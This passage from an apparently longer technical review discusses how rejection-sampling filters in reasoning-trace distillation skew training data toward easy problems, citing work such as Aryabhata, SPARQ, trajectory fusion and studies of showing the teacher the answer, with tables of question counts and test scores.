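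In mathematics, Yu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a small clean set with a larger mixed one. A 1.7-billion-parameter student model scored 20.4% after training on 512 right-answer traces, and 26.4% when the researchers added five times as many wrong-answer traces. The benefit shrank as the number of right-answer traces grew. A developer with very few right-answer traces may therefore do better to keep the wrong-answer ones, although the experiment does not show that they are as useful as more right-answer traces.

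### Which problems the filter removes

Rejection sampling changes the balance of a dataset even when the answer key is correct and the checker makes no mistakes. If the teacher solves a problem with probability $p$, then $K$ attempts yield $Kp$ accepted traces on average. A problem the teacher solves nine times in ten therefore gets nine times the weight of one it solves once in ten, and a problem it never solves contributes no traces.

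In *Aryabhata*, Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) give exact counts for about 130,000 mathematics questions. To build a model for India's Joint Entrance Examination, they had a model merged from three open ones attempt each question four times. They trained on only 10% of the traces from the easiest group, and the last column shows the effect.

| Right attempts out of four | Questions | Share of questions | Accepted traces | Share of accepted traces | Share after cutting the easiest |
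|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,470 | 24% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 9,647 | 7% | 9,647 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 9,066 | 7% | 18,132 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 12,643 | 10% | 37,929 | 11% | 41% |
| 4 | 67,247 | 52% | 268,988 | 80% | 29% |

Discarding wrong-answer traces would have removed almost a quarter of the questions from the fine-tuning data, and questions that the model always solved supplied four fifths of the accepted traces. Some of the 31,470 lost questions may have had wrong answer keys instead of being hard. Unusual notation probably explains few of the losses, because GPT-4o-mini reviewed answers that the matching rules did not accept. A science developer who relies on matching rules alone can lose half of the right answers because of notation.

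Rastogi and colleagues kept the questions lost to filtering for reinforcement learning and allowed up to 64 attempts at the hardest ones. If the model solves a question 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 8% with four attempts and 73% with 64. If the answer key is wrong, the extra attempts only raise the risk of rewarding a wrong answer that matches it.

### Hard problems and invalid problems

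Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) studied the bias towards easy problems on a larger scale in *SPARQ*. A 27-billion-parameter model wrote new mathematics problems with intended answers, and a nine-billion-parameter student attempted each problem 16 times. The researchers kept the problems that the student solved between 10% and 90% of the time, and trained the student on its successful attempts. This raised the student's accuracy on MATH from 38% to as much as 47%.

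Havrilla and colleagues then removed 75% of the traces for problems that the student solved at least half the time. With 100,000 generated problems, accuracy rose by 0.075 points, which is too little to count as a gain. With 300,000 problems, the same cut reduced the training set from 500,000 traces to 350,000, and accuracy fell. They suggest that the larger set already had enough hard problems, so removing easy ones no longer helped. All of these traces had passed the answer check, so the experiment tests a correction for the filter's bias rather than the filter itself.

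The less often the student had solved a problem, the more often the problem or its intended answer was faulty. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve about 1,000 of the problems, and counted a problem and its answer as invalid if Gemini's answer differed from the intended one. One problem asks for a quadratic polynomial with real coefficients, the root −2*i* and the constant term 5. The intended solution finds *x*² + 4, which has the right roots, but then adds 5 to get *x*² + 9, which changes the roots. The right answer is 1.25*x*² + 5. The student answered *x*² + 9 in two of its 16 attempts, enough for the problem to pass the filter and for those two attempts to become training data.

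Even so, training on harder problems worked better. With about 33,000 examples, training on problems that the student solved about 20% of the time gave a MATH score more than 2.5 points higher than training on problems that it solved about 80% of the time. The harder problems also had more invalid answers, so the benefit of difficulty outweighed any harm from those answers, though they may still have done some. A filter that removes most wrong traces by removing hard problems could therefore leave a worse training set.

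Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that losing hard problems matters less than it might seem. They trained two student models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, only on problems that each had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. The sets had 444 and 643 problems, with many traces for each, and the students improved about as much as with 3,000 randomly chosen problems. The traces came from a separate teacher model, so the students could learn a way of working from easy problems. But the tests were in mathematics, where a few hundred problems can cover most of the common techniques. In engineering, the lost problems may be the only ones about a particular device or sign convention.

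### Using the failed attempts

Deng and colleagues keep some failed attempts and join them to a successful one, a method they call trajectory fusion. They sampled 16 traces per problem from a seven-billion-parameter teacher. In one collection of problems, the teacher almost always solved about 40% and almost never solved about 18%. The rest had mixed results, so they supplied both right and wrong traces to join.

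If a share $r$ of the attempts at a problem is wrong, and these contain $u$ different wrong answers, the method adds up to

$$k = \min(k_{\max},\ \alpha\, r\, u)$$

wrong traces, as a whole number, where $\alpha$ and $k_{\max}$ are settings. For the gas problem, a fused trace might give the attempt that ends in 8.0 kJ, a short remark that something is wrong, and then a correct solution. The table compares average scores on six mathematics tests after training on the correct traces alone and on the fused ones.

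| Student | Examples | Correct traces only | Fused traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15,000 | 27.9% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100,000 | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 15,000 | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 100,000 | 50.2% | 52.3% |

Both versions used the same problems and the same correct traces, so the wrong attempts and the remarks account for the gain, though part of it may come from the examples being longer. Variety among the errors also mattered. With the same number of wrong traces, a student model scored 43.2% on MATH when the traces had different wrong answers and 40.7% when they all had the most common wrong answer. Science data could have this problem, because a sign convention can produce the same wrong answer repeatedly.

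Trajectory fusion drops any problem without a correct attempt, so it does not bring back the hardest ones. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes giving the teacher hints when it gets stuck. The teacher had solved only 768 problems unaided, and a student trained on just those traces did little better than one trained on the unfiltered attempts. The repaired traces gave larger gains on competition problems and more high-scoring solutions.

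A simpler repair, which *STaR* also used, is to show the teacher the right answer. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compared unfiltered traces, correct traces only, and several ways of using the known answer. The chosen method keeps the correct traces and has the model revise the wrong ones with the answer in view. Showing the answer for every problem and asking for an explanation made the student worse.

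*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that showing the teacher the answer, with an otherwise identical pipeline, lowered the student's score on 500 MATH problems by 16.2 points. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. Telling the teacher to derive the result first recovered about two thirds of the loss. All the traces had passed the same answer filter.
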